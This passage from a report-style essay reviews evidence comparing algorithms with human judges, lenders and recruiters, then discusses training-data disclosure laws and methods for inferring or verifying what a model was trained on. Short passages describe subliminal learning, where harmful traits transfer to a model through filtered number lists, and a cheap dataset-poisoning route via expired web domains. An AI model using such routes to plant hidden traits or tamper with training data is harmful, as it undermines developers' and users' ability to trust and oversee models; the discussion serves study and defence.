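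In the real trial, the judge agreed with the recommendations about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing them, but made about as many errors as before. Always following the recommendations would have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judge, mainly because it would have meant demanding cash from more people who would have behaved. A language model's decisions were also worse than the judge's.

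This study measured something different from the one in the mid-Atlantic city, so their seemingly contradictory results may be compatible. In the Wisconsin cases without advice, the score-based recommendation was cash bail 36.5% of the time, and the judge demanded it 25.2% of the time. Angelova and colleagues compared their algorithm with judges at the same release rate, so it could not do worse by being too strict. The Wisconsin recommendations could do worse for that reason, even if the underlying score ranked defendants well. The algorithms and judges were different too. A county choosing whether to adopt a tool needs a comparison like the Wisconsin one, made with its own tool and cut-off.

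### Measuring and removing a racial gap

The same comparison of lenient and strict judges can show whether a model discriminates. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) counts a model as discriminatory if it recommends release at different rates for Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The researchers couldn't observe that potential in jailed defendants, but they needed only a few averages for each group. They estimated these by extrapolating from the results of 268 New York judges to what would happen if every defendant were released.

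They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. They also estimated the share of each group who would commit misconduct and whom their model would nevertheless release, which was 22.6% for white defendants and 21.3% for Black defendants. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the model's release rate among people who would commit misconduct:

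white: 22.6 / 34.6 = 65%

Black: 21.3 / 43.6 = 49%

The racial gap in release rates averaged 7.9 percentage points across all defendants, although race was not an input. The gap was small and not statistically significant among defendants who would not have committed misconduct. Most of the discrimination therefore came from a higher release rate for white defendants among those who would have.

In a study of the judges themselves, published in 2022, the same three economists put the gap in actual release decisions in New York at about four points. The model would thus have been more discriminatory than the people it replaced, by this measure and at the same overall release rate. Kleinberg and colleagues had found that a model could reduce crime and racial disparities in the city together, but they measured disparity by the racial makeup of the people in jail, and a developer can write such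 a goal into the release rule. Arnold and colleagues' model had no such goal. "Less biased than judges" can therefore be true or false of models trained on much the same records, depending on the definition and on what the developer asked for. (In both studies "misconduct" includes new arrests, which partly reflect where police look.)

An outsider who has a model's recommendations, the defendants' race and the court records could make this measurement even if the developer disclosed nothing about how the model was trained.

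In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) then removed the gap. Suppose that among defendants with equal potential for misconduct, Black defendants have 0.5 more past convictions on average, perhaps because police watched them more closely. A model that adds two points of risk for each conviction will score them one point higher on average. The remedy is to subtract 0.5 from each Black defendant's conviction count, adjust every other input by its own average gap, and retrain the model. An easier version keeps the original model and subtracts the average gap in scores from each Black defendant's score.

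A conventional model for New York gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than it gave white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The corrected model closed the gap, and its mean squared error was 12.1% lower. Two separate changes produced what the researchers call a rare "free lunch". Correcting for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants reduced the error by about 12.5%, and removing the racial gap then increased it slightly.

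The remedy raises a legal problem because it treats defendants differently by race in order to treat equally risky ones alike. Arnold and colleagues say its standing under US law is unclear. The remedy also satisfies only one definition of fairness, and the dispute about COMPAS showed that no remedy can satisfy them all.

### COMPAS and untrained people

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk but only 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a higher-risk rating meant about the same for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants rated higher risk went on to reoffend.

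A risk tool's flags can be equally accurate for two groups even though it wrongly flags a larger share of the non-reoffenders in one of them. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people reoffend in one group and 200 of 1,000 in another. In each group, the tool flags 70% of the reoffenders, and 70% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group it flags 500 people, including 150 who do not reoffend, or 30% of all non-reoffenders. In the second it flags 200, including 60 who do not reoffend, or 7.5%. When groups reoffend at different rates, a tool cannot equalise all three percentages except in special cases. The same arithmetic applies to a judge, so a gap in one of these measures does not show that software is worse than people.

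In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid paid 400 people online to read short descriptions of Broward defendants and predict who would reoffend. The participants were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. Their errors were also similar. Without being told anyone's race, the participants wrongly predicted reoffending for 37% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 27% of the white ones, compared with 40% and 25% for COMPAS.

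Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and got nearly the same accuracy. They then changed the conditions that had made the task easier for the volunteers. Dressel and Farid had told people after every case whether they were right, but judges seldom get such quick feedback. Nearly half of the defendants in the original data reoffended, while serious reoffending is usually much rarer.

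| Task | Volunteers with feedback | Volunteers without feedback | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest (48% of defendants) | 64% | 62% | 65% |
| Arrest for a violent crime (11% of defendants) | 83% | 60% | 89% |

Without feedback, people predicted far too many violent crimes, even though the researchers had told them how rare these were. Predicting no violent crime for anyone would also have scored 89%, so that score alone doesn't show predictive skill. A ranking test avoids this problem. Using data on another tool, the Level of Service Inventory, Lin and colleagues measured what share of the eventual reoffenders were in the half of the list ranked riskiest. For one group of offenders, when the volunteers had detailed descriptions, the half they ranked riskiest contained 58% of the reoffenders, compared with 74% for the tool. Extra details about work, education and drug use improved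 the researchers' own statistical model but hardly helped the volunteers.

These experiments gave people and tools much the same cases and outcomes. Their main weakness is that the participants were untrained volunteers rather than judges. The volunteers read one-paragraph descriptions, which left out both useful facts and distractions found in real case files.

### Loans with and without a loan officer

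Like courts, lenders don't observe how the people they turned down would have behaved. One way around this is to assign applications at random to a person or an algorithm. Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams studied a car lender that did this. Loans assessed by the algorithm earned about 10% more profit than loans assessed by people, partly because fewer borrowers defaulted and partly because the algorithm charged higher interest, which hardly benefits borrowers.

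Robert Bartlett and colleagues looked for discrimination in mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, guarantee against default. These companies charge the lender for each loan's risk according to a fixed table. Once the lender has paid, it no longer bears the risk of default, so any difference in interest rates between ethnic groups that remains after accounting for this charge cannot reflect that risk.

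Their 2019 draft reported that Black and Latino borrowers paid more, and that the gap was 40% smaller at online lenders that used algorithms than at lenders with face-to-face meetings. The version published in 2022 found similar gaps at both kinds of lender for these mortgages, and smaller gaps at online lenders only for some loans insured by another agency, the Federal Housing Administration. People still quote the 40% as evidence that machines discriminate less. The disparity persisted without a loan officer, perhaps because a pricing algorithm can learn which customers are unlikely to shop around. Borrowers also chose their own lenders, so the two kinds of lender may have had different customers.

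Evidence from the pandemic favours automation more clearly. Under the Paycheck Protection Program, banks issued loans to small firms while the government bore the losses. Sabrina Howell and colleagues found that Black-owned firms got these loans mostly from automated lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms. Because this change occurred within the same banks, it is good evidence that something about the manual process had kept these firms from getting loans. But the lenders did not need to predict default, so the study provides little evidence about models that do.

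Will Dobbie and colleagues studied a British lender that judged its loan examiners by short-term results. Using the near-random assignment of examiners, they found that the examiners turned down too many immigrants and older applicants who would have been profitable in the long run. A model trained to predict long-run profit could have removed this bias and earned more, but one trained on the short-term measure would probably have repeated it. The training objective would have mattered more than the choice between people and machines, and a refusal letter would not have shown an applicant which model the lender used.

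### Hiring experiments with a human comparison

Recruiters' records have the same gap, which Bo Cowgill partly filled with an experiment at a technology company. A model trained on the company's past hiring picked out promising résumés, and these applicants were randomly assigned to go straight to an interview or through the usual human screening.

The candidates the model chose were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer, and they were more productive once hired. The gain came largely from applicants recruiters had tended to undervalue, such as people without a referral or a degree from an elite college.

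The model was trained on the recruiters' decisions but did not copy their preferences because, Cowgill argues, the recruiters were inconsistent. They usually passed over applicants they disfavored but sometimes interviewed them, and the training data recorded how well those few did. Had the recruiters rejected them every time, the model would have had no such results to learn from and would probably have kept the bias. Whether a hiring model corrects or repeats past discrimination can therefore depend on how inconsistent the earlier decisions were, which a buyer cannot know without an account of the training data.

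Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman found that a model's design also matters. Using a large company's records, they compared its recruiters with two kinds of algorithm. Both algorithms chose applicants who were more likely to be hired after an interview than the recruiters' choices were. The conventional algorithm, which favoured people like those who had succeeded before, selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. The other gave extra credit to applicants about whom the company had little evidence, so that it could learn more, and selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. The study was a simulation on past applications, but it compared people and models on the same pool.

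In an experiment on recruitment for technology jobs, Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci had people assess applicants with or without an AI score. Assessors rated women lower than men when they had no score, but the gap closed when they had one. A different tool, biased against women, could have widened the gap.

Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel ran a larger experiment in which either a person or an AI voice agent interviewed each of 70,000 applicants, mostly for customer-service jobs. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, but human recruiters made the final decision in both groups. The experiment shows that the software was good at drawing out useful answers, but it didn't test whether the software would judge those answers better or more fairly than recruiters.

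### Audits of language models without a human comparison

In most research on language models in hiring, an auditor instead submits the same résumé under different names and checks whether the model's assessment changes. The method comes from experiments like Mullainathan's on employers.

Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested three models that match résumés to job descriptions. White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85% of their tests, and female-associated names in 11%. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had several chatbot models score about 361,000 résumés. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men but scored Black men lower, enough to change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) added realistic details to the instructions, such as the company's name and how selective it was. With these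 details, every model they tested favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%.

None of these three audits had recruiters assess the same résumés, so they can't show whether the models are more or less biased than recruiters. They can still show that a model responds to a name when it shouldn't, which is discriminatory bias however recruiters behave. Developers have since replaced most of the models, so the figures may not describe current ones.

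A human figure from another study can't replace a comparison on the same decisions. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to large US employers and found that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by about two percentage points. That looks close to the effects that An and colleagues report, but the jobs and résumés were different, and so were the outcomes, which were a reply from an employer in one study and a score above a researcher's chosen cut-off in the other.

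In a 2025 experiment by Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues, 528 people who were not professional recruiters chose between job applicants of different races. They chose applicants of each race at equal rates when they worked alone or with an unbiased AI. When a simulated AI favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time, so human review did little to protect applicants from a biased model in this experiment. Participants may have chosen at equal rates without AI partly because they knew researchers were watching.

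### Rejection by every employer

Comparing one model with one recruiter also misses what happens when many employers use similar models. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 30% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five will reject a qualified applicant is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If they all use the same model, the chance is 30%, even though each employer's error rate is the same as before.

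Buying models from different companies may not help much. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models on standard tests and on a résumé-screening task. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made similar errors, but so did large and accurate models from different companies. Karvonen and Marks similarly found that all the models they tested leaned towards the same groups.

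Similar errors can also harm employers. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) proved that a group of firms can hire worse employees when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. When firms judge applicants separately, a good applicant whom one firm overlooks still has a chance at the next.

People share prejudices too, so finding out whether models make this worse requires comparing them with people. Connor Toups and colleagues (2023) found that, in text, speech and image tasks, commercial systems all failed the same users more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and that improving a single system rarely helped those users. When doctors and models assessed the same skin images, the rate of shared failure differed by skin tone among the models but not among the doctors. Assessing skin images is very different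 from screening résumés, and no comparable study of recruiters and language models has yet followed the same applicants across employers.

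## What disclosures about training contain and how they can be checked

A list of what each vendor trained on could help an employer judge whether two vendors' résumé models are likely to reject the same applicants. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed a format for such disclosures in 2018. It took the idea from electronics, where even a cheap component comes with a sheet giving its tested limits. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and who maintains it.

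In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that give a finished model's intended uses and its accuracy for different groups. Their template has a section on training data, but they accepted that developers might not be able to share the details. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, which found that only 44.2% of models had a model card.

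### What two laws require

Some disclosure is now compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, open or closed, to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the official form and sets out what the summary must cover. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their datasets.

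| What an account of training would state | What a user could judge from it | EU summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Which kinds of case are rare or missing | Large public datasets, the largest scraped websites, other sources in general terms | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Selection rules | Whether a case's chance of entering the data depended on its answer | How crawlers behaved, how the provider removed illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or altered the data, and why |
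| Dates | Whether test cases could have leaked into training | Period of scraping | Periods of collection, dates of first use |
| Labelling | What quantity the model learned to predict | Not required | Types of label |
| Objective | What training rewarded, such as guessing | Not required | Only how the datasets serve the system's purpose |
| Post-training | Why outputs differ from the corpus | The data, but not the rewards | The data, but not the rewards |
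| Later changes | Whether an old test still applies | A version label, with links to earlier versions | New documentation after a substantial change |

Neither law requires disclosure of the objective, although it can matter more than everything else in the table. For example, a full list of the insurance records used to train the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would not have shown a buyer that the algorithm predicted cost.

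The EU summary also leaves out the exact mix of sources and gives the amount of data only in three very broad ranges. Two developers could therefore truthfully publish the same list of sources even if their training data differed substantially. Suppose both use the same gossip forum and the same encyclopaedia, and 70% of the forum's answers to some question repeat a myth, compared with 10% of the encyclopaedia's. If one developer takes 90% of the relevant text from the forum and the other takes 10%, the myth makes up 64% of the answers in the first corpus and 16% in the second.

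These omissions make more sense because the summary is mainly meant to help people enforce their rights, especially copyright. A newspaper, for example, may want to know whether a developer scraped its website, and the summary must list the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content, though small companies can list fewer. The European Commission also hopes that companies building on a model will use the summary to assess how diverse its data are, but that is hard to do without knowing the mix of data.

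### The legal position at the end of 2026

The EU requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for published summaries and had found five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider.

At that time the Commission could not yet punish providers. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

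The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it does not plan to check whether particular works were in the training data. A false summary could therefore go undetected unless a whistleblower, a competitor or a copyright owner produced evidence against it.

AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. The judge accepted that dataset details could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not claimed that its own datasets, or its methods for cleaning them, were unique.

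### From almost nothing to almost everything

Companies differ widely in what they publish. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers out of 100 for how much they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024, but the researchers had changed some of the criteria and some of the companies, so the fall isn't an exact measure of growing secrecy. Training data remained one of the areas where companies disclosed least.

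OLMo 3, one of Ai2's open models, is at the other extreme. Users can find the information in every row of the table above for it, including how the rewards worked. This also lets outsiders check the account, for example by rerunning part of the training. If a model is documented only by a one-page summary, they have to rely on indirect methods.

### Estimating the influence of one training example

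An auditor who has a model, its training data and one strange output may want to know which examples were responsible. The direct test is to remove each example in turn and retrain, but millions of training runs would be impractical. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted the influence function from statistics to approximate this test.

Assume that training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss, and give one training example a small extra weight ε. The best parameters then shift by some amount Δ. At the old minimum the gradient of the average loss, its slope in each parameter, was zero. After the shift it is about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves. The extra weight contributes ε∇L(train), where ∇L(train) is the gradient of the loss on that example. At the new minimum the two must cancel:

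HΔ + ε∇L(train) = 0, so Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

A shift of Δ changes the loss on a test case by about ∇L(test)ᵀΔ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of the training example on the test case:

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

A positive value means that the example makes the model worse on this test case. Removing one of n examples is the same as setting ε = −1/n, so removing this example should lower the test loss by its influence divided by n.

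A model with a single parameter θ predicts the same delivery time for every parcel and has loss ½(actual − θ)². If it is trained on 1,000 parcels that took five days on average, θ = 5 and H = 1. One of them took 45 days, so its gradient is 5 − 45 = −40. A new parcel took four days, so its gradient is 5 − 4 = 1. The influence is −(1 × 1 × −40) = 40, so removing the late parcel should lower the loss on the new one by 40/1,000, or 0.040. Recalculating the average without the late parcel gives a true reduction of 0.039.

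The method is much less dependable for large networks. With 7 billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers must approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, but training usually stops earlier. For a small image network that had not fully converged, Koh and Liang's estimates had a correlation of .86 with the measured effects of retraining. In 2021 Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found that the estimates were often wrong for deeper networks. Juhan Bae and colleagues later showed that, in neural networks, the formula comes closer to estimating the effect of continued training than the effect of retraining. The continued training starts from the current parameters, with the example removed and a penalty for moving far from the model's present outputs.

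In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic approximated the influence of training texts on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that a text could lose nearly all its influence when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the test sentence. Such estimates are useful for suggesting which texts affected a model's output, but confirming them still requires retraining. In Rosser and Lee's experiments on OLMo 3, retraining usually did not confirm similar suggestions.

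### Matching outputs to training text

Searching for matching text takes less computation and doesn't require the model's parameters, though it does require the corpus. Ai2's OLMoTrace, released in 2025, finds passages in an OLMo model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data. Within seconds, it selects the longest and most distinctive passages and shows the documents that contain them. In its developers' evaluation, the first document shown scored about 1.8 for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3.

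The developers warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer or as evidence that the answer is true. Documents that the model paraphrased will not appear, and a document that had no effect on the answer may appear because it shares a stock phrase with it.

Counting associations across the whole corpus can reveal more than matching single passages. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, had an earlier OLMo model complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures eats or wears. For each dish or garment, they looked for documents that mentioned it near the culture's name and were mainly about that culture. They would count miso soup as a memorised association with Japan, for example, if an unusually large share of the documents mentioning miso soup met both conditions for Japanese culture.

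By this measure, 46% of the foods and 26% of the clothes came from memorised associations. Many of the rest were things like T-shirts, which the model gave to more than half of the cultures, or borrowings, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbour. The percentages depend on the researchers' cut-off, which was a score at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average for the cultures that received the item. Among seven cultures, no score can be more than √6, or about 2.4, standard deviations above the average. A dish that the model gave to six or seven cultures could therefore never count as memorised, however strong the evidence in the corpus. (Li and colleagues used a different rule for five or fewer.)

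### Testing whether a text was in the training data

When the corpus is secret, an outsider can try membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular text. Training raises the probability a model assigns to its training texts, so the simplest test measures the probability the model assigns to the text and, if it is unusually high, concludes that the text was in the corpus. This test requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide.

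Michael Duan and colleagues (2024) found that most methods for detecting whether a text was in a language model's training data did little better than chance when the texts being compared came from the same collection, although early tests had looked promising. Large models are typically trained on each text only once or a few times, so a single text has little effect on the model. An ordinary sentence can also have a low loss without having been in the training data, because it resembles thousands of others.

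Some of the earlier success was due to a selection effect like the one in Wu and Zhang's photographs. Researchers had often used older articles as examples of training text and articles written after the model's release as examples of text it was not trained on, so a method could score well by detecting an article's date. Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr showed in 2024 that simple classifiers that did not use the model at all could beat the published methods on such tests.

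An author who plans ahead can get better evidence by creating 1,000 random strings, picking one by lot, and putting it on a web page. If that page is not in a later model's training data, the chance that the model gives the published string a higher probability than any of the other 999 is one in 1,000. This calculation needs no assumption about the corpus, because the author chose the string at random. The method can still miss pages that were in the corpus, since a model may not memorise a string that appears only once and developers may filter out gibberish. It also can't be used for texts published without such a string.

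### Inferring what a hidden corpus contains

An outsider may care more about the general makeup of a corpus than about any one document. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this makeup in how models handle two statements of the same fact. They used married couples in which one spouse appeared more than 100,000 times in an OLMo corpus and the other fewer than 1,000 times. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 confirmed 71% of the marriages when the question named the more common spouse first, but only 45% when the names were swapped. When both names were common, the order made almost no difference.

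Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose corpora are not public, showed the same pattern. He et al. take this as a clue to which names are common or rare in the hidden data. But names that are famous in one large collection of English text are probably famous in most others, so the clue does little to distinguish one corpus from another. They also counted any "yes" to a true statement as recognition of the fact, so a model that tended to agree whenever a famous name came first would have produced the same result.

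More specific evidence comes from tokenizers, the components that divide text into the fragments a model processes. A common kind starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. The order of these joins limits which mixtures of languages the sample could have contained. Jonathan Hayase and colleagues used this order in 2024 to estimate that 39% of the text used to build GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English. A developer can build a tokenizer from one mixture and train the model on another, so the estimate may not hold for the model's training data.

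Test scores also carry traces of the corpus. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models from scratch on four known collections of web text. With P(w) for the share of the corpus made up by the word w, and Q(w) for its share of a test, they measured the mismatch as

−Σ Q(w) log P(w)

A lower value means that the corpus often uses the words in the test. The researchers trained models on different selections from one collection, keeping between 20% and 100% of the documents and choosing them to suit a group of seven tests. They trained every model on the same amount of text. Average accuracy on those seven tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in the mismatch, but accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend.

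Kim and colleagues found strong evidence that word frequencies help to predict scores, but an outsider can't use a score to infer what is in a hidden corpus. The study held the training recipe and model size fixed, whereas a commercial model's high score could also come from a bigger network, better post-training or leaked test questions.

### A wrong guess about computing power

Outsiders can struggle to infer even a single number, such as the amount of computing used to train a model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that public estimates of this figure for Anthropic's models had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

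A discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, shows how such an estimate can go wrong. Vladimir Nesov, who had estimated about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for some of the Claude Opus models, revised several assumptions after the announcement. A common rule puts the number of operations at six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. (For these models, only the parameters used for each token count.)

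| | Parameters used per token | Training tokens per parameter | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier guess | 650 billion | 120 | about 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Revised guess | 450 billion | 60 | about 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

Moderate changes to two unknown quantities reduce the total by a factor of four. Nesov could make either guess match beliefs about Anthropic's costs by also changing the assumed efficiency of its chips. Even an inference from the company's statement could be wrong about a given model, since the statement covered "most" models and didn't identify them.

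### True descriptions that miss what matters

A developer can describe the content of its data accurately and still leave out what shaped the model. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, that copy answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

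Harmful traits passed on in the same way. When the first model had learned to give harmful advice, a copy trained on numbers it generated sometimes gave such advice too, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different families, so the numbers did not contain a message about owls that any model could learn. Shared starting parameters seem to explain the effect. The researchers proved that if two models start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on the first model's outputs moves the second towards the first, whatever the outputs are about. The experiments used narrow fine-tuning, and it is unclear how much the effect matters in ordinary commercial training.

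An honest datasheet would have described the training data as lists of numbers, and a person who read every list would have found nothing wrong. The useful information was which model had written the lists. The EU form requires providers to name any general-purpose models on the market whose outputs they trained on, and to give some information about other models they used. For this problem, that entry could be more useful than the list of websites.

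Even OLMo 3's documentation has this limit. Ai2 created some of the pairs of better and worse answers using models from Alibaba's Qwen family, whose training data are not public. Subliminal transfer from Qwen is unlikely because the models start from different parameters, but OLMo 3 could still learn patterns that are visible in Qwen's answers.

A description of the corpus also leaves out the effect of rewards in post-training. Radar Digital, citing Kaplan's article, reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text before post-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Differences in how the company ran the tests may account for some of the increase, but a buyer who knew only about the pretraining would have had no reason to expect an increase.

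### Why developers keep training secret

Competition is the usual reason developers withhold details about training. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose details of the data or training, citing competition and safety. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that publishing the company's compute figures had a competitive downside but thought the issue too important to keep secret, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

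Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to withhold some details about training, but not all of them. A carefully tuned mixture of sources may have cost millions of dollars in experiments, and a rival could copy it quickly. Knowing that a hospital algorithm predicts cost is very useful to a hospital but of little use to a rival. The European Commission makes a similar distinction by requiring less detail about licensed and private data than about public datasets, although it lets developers keep the mixture secret and doesn't require them to disclose the objective.

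Developers also keep their training sources secret because they fear lawsuits, in which a list of sources can become evidence of copyright infringement. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. This fear hardly justifies withholding the list from writers, who need it to find out whether they have a claim, and it is no reason to hide how raters scored answers or when data collection ended.

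Publishing the web addresses of training data can help attackers tamper with it. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that, for about $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired web domains to control 0.01% of the images in some public datasets. The datasets listed web addresses, so the attacker would have known which domains to buy. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping copies or checksums of the original files, or by publishing the selection rules without individual addresses.

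Privacy is another reason not to release raw data such as users' conversations or patients' records, but a developer can still describe how it chose and labelled the data.

### Checking an account without publishing the data

Confidential inspection avoids some of these conflicts because inspectors can examine secrets that a public summary would omit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. But the public then has to trust the inspectors, who may depend on the company for continued access. The inspectors may also never have looked at the data relevant to a buyer with an unusual use for the model.

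Cryptography could reduce how much an inspector has to take on trust. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed in 2023 that the developer record a hash of the training data, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data, and save copies of the model during training. An inspector can later confirm that the data match the hash and rerun the training between two saved copies, using the declared data and settings. If the result is not very close to the second copy, the developer's account of the training is false. The match will not be exact, because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the inspector has to decide how large a discrepancy to accept, and a developer could try to hide a small amount of undeclared data within that margin.
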